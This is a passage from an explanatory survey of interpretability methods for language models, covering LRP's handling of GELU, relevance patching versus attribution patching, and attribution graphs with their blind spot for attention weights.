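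The rule of equal shares gives each of N multiplied factors 1/N of the relevance, so the explanation depends on how the network groups the multiplication. If a network computes a × b × c in one step, each factor gets a third. If it computes a × b first and then multiplies by c, a and b get a quarter each and c gets half. Sundararajan and colleagues made the same objection to DeepLIFT, which can give different explanations for networks that compute the same function. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) compares LRP with the more direct method of removing one input at a time, and the two do not always agree.

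LRP needs a separate rule for the activation function in a transformer's MLPs. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that early versions of LRP for transformers, including that of Ali and colleagues, had no such rule. Many language models use the GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, which multiplies its input x by Φ(x), the probability that a standard normal random number is below x. The GELU reaches its lowest point at x = −0.75, where its output is −0.17 and its slope is almost exactly zero. Instead of this slope, the LRP rule uses Φ(−0.75) = 0.227, which it treats as a fixed multiplier.

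*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) uses such multipliers in attribution patching. Its method, relevance patching, keeps the difference between the two activations but replaces the gradient with the coefficient from LRP. If a patch moves the GELU's input from −0.75 to 0, the output rises by 0.17. The fixed multiplier predicts exactly that, while the slope predicts 0.0006. If the patch moves the input from −0.75 to 2, the output rises by 2.12. The multiplier predicts only 0.62, still much closer than the slope's 0.002.

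They tested eight language models on 100 pairs of prompts like Nanda's and measured how well the estimates correlated with the results of real patching. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 with attribution patching and 0.956 with relevance patching. A few very large errors can greatly lower a correlation, so the 0.006 does not mean that every estimate was useless. Relevance patching also brought large gains for the residual stream, but smaller ones for attention outputs.

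Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also compared relevance patching with integrated gradients on circuits for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. The circuits were made of features from sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that rewrite a model's activations as a long list of mostly inactive units. The two methods found about equally faithful circuits, but integrated gradients used ten steps while relevance patching needed a single backward pass. The researchers did not test relevance patching against AtP*, so it is unclear which is better when attention is saturated.

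Nanda, who had described attribution patching and co-written the AtP* paper, also co-wrote *RelP*. *RelP* cites the 2010 explanation vectors, DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and the shattered-gradients paper, and mentions that integrated gradients mitigate saturation. It thus linked this older work to the patching literature, where the saturation problem had been found independently. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which proposes another way to score a model's parts, cites both *RelP* and the shattered-gradients paper.

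### Attribution graphs and what they hold fixed

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic rely even more heavily on fixed quantities in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). Their attribution graphs show how a model arrives at its answer to one prompt, as a network of features that influence one another and the output. They first train a cross-layer transcoder, a substitute for the MLPs whose features are easier to interpret than neurons. For each prompt, they then build a version of the model that holds every attention weight and normalization divisor at its original value and adds fixed error terms to correct the transcoder's errors.

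With these quantities fixed, the path from one feature to the next contains only additions and multiplications by constants. The effect of one feature on another is the first feature's activation times a constant weight, and the effects from all sources sum to the second feature's total input. Because the method measures effects on this input, it leaves out the second feature's activation function, much as Erhan and colleagues had maximized a unit's input rather than its output. The calculation therefore contains no nonlinear function whose slope could saturate. The researchers applied the method to simple behaviours of an 18-layer model.

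A drawback of the graph is that it treats attention as fixed. Suppose the two tokens in the earlier example have values of 3 and 1. With a score gap of 8, the head outputs 2.9993, and the graph correctly attributes nearly all of this to A. If a change in A's key lowered the gap to −8, the output would fall to 1.0007. The key influences the output only through the attention weight, so the graph has no link for this effect and gives the key no score. Attribution patching would give the key a score, but one that is far too small.

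This omission matters most when the hard part of a task is computing which tokens to attend to. In Nanda's example, a graph could show that a late head copied "Mary" to the end of the sentence, but not why the head attended to "Mary" rather than "John".

A graph also describes the substitute model, so researchers need to check it against the original model. The open-source program *circuit-tracer*, available on PyPI, computes the direct effects of features, error terms and input tokens. It also lets users set features to new values and observe how the model's output changes. This can reveal errors that the graph alone would not show, including those caused by attention shifting when a feature changes.

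Later work has tried to explain the attention weights themselves. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) described attention patterns in terms of pairs of features and added this information to the graphs. An attention score is a product of a query and a key, so if each is a sum of contributions from features, the score is a sum with one term for each pair. These terms explain the score before the softmax, so they don't shrink when the softmax saturates. They don't by themselves explain the weight, which also depends on the scores of the other tokens. A token with a score of 8 gets 99.97 percent of the attention if the only other token scores 0, but half if the other token also scores 8.

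*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, presented in 2026, uses a method called ACC++, which looks for the small components of the residual stream that cause a head to attend from one token to another and traces them back to the parts of the model that produced them. ACC++ requires neither patching nor a substitute model. It needs only a single forward pass, so it avoids the saturated gradients of a backward pass.
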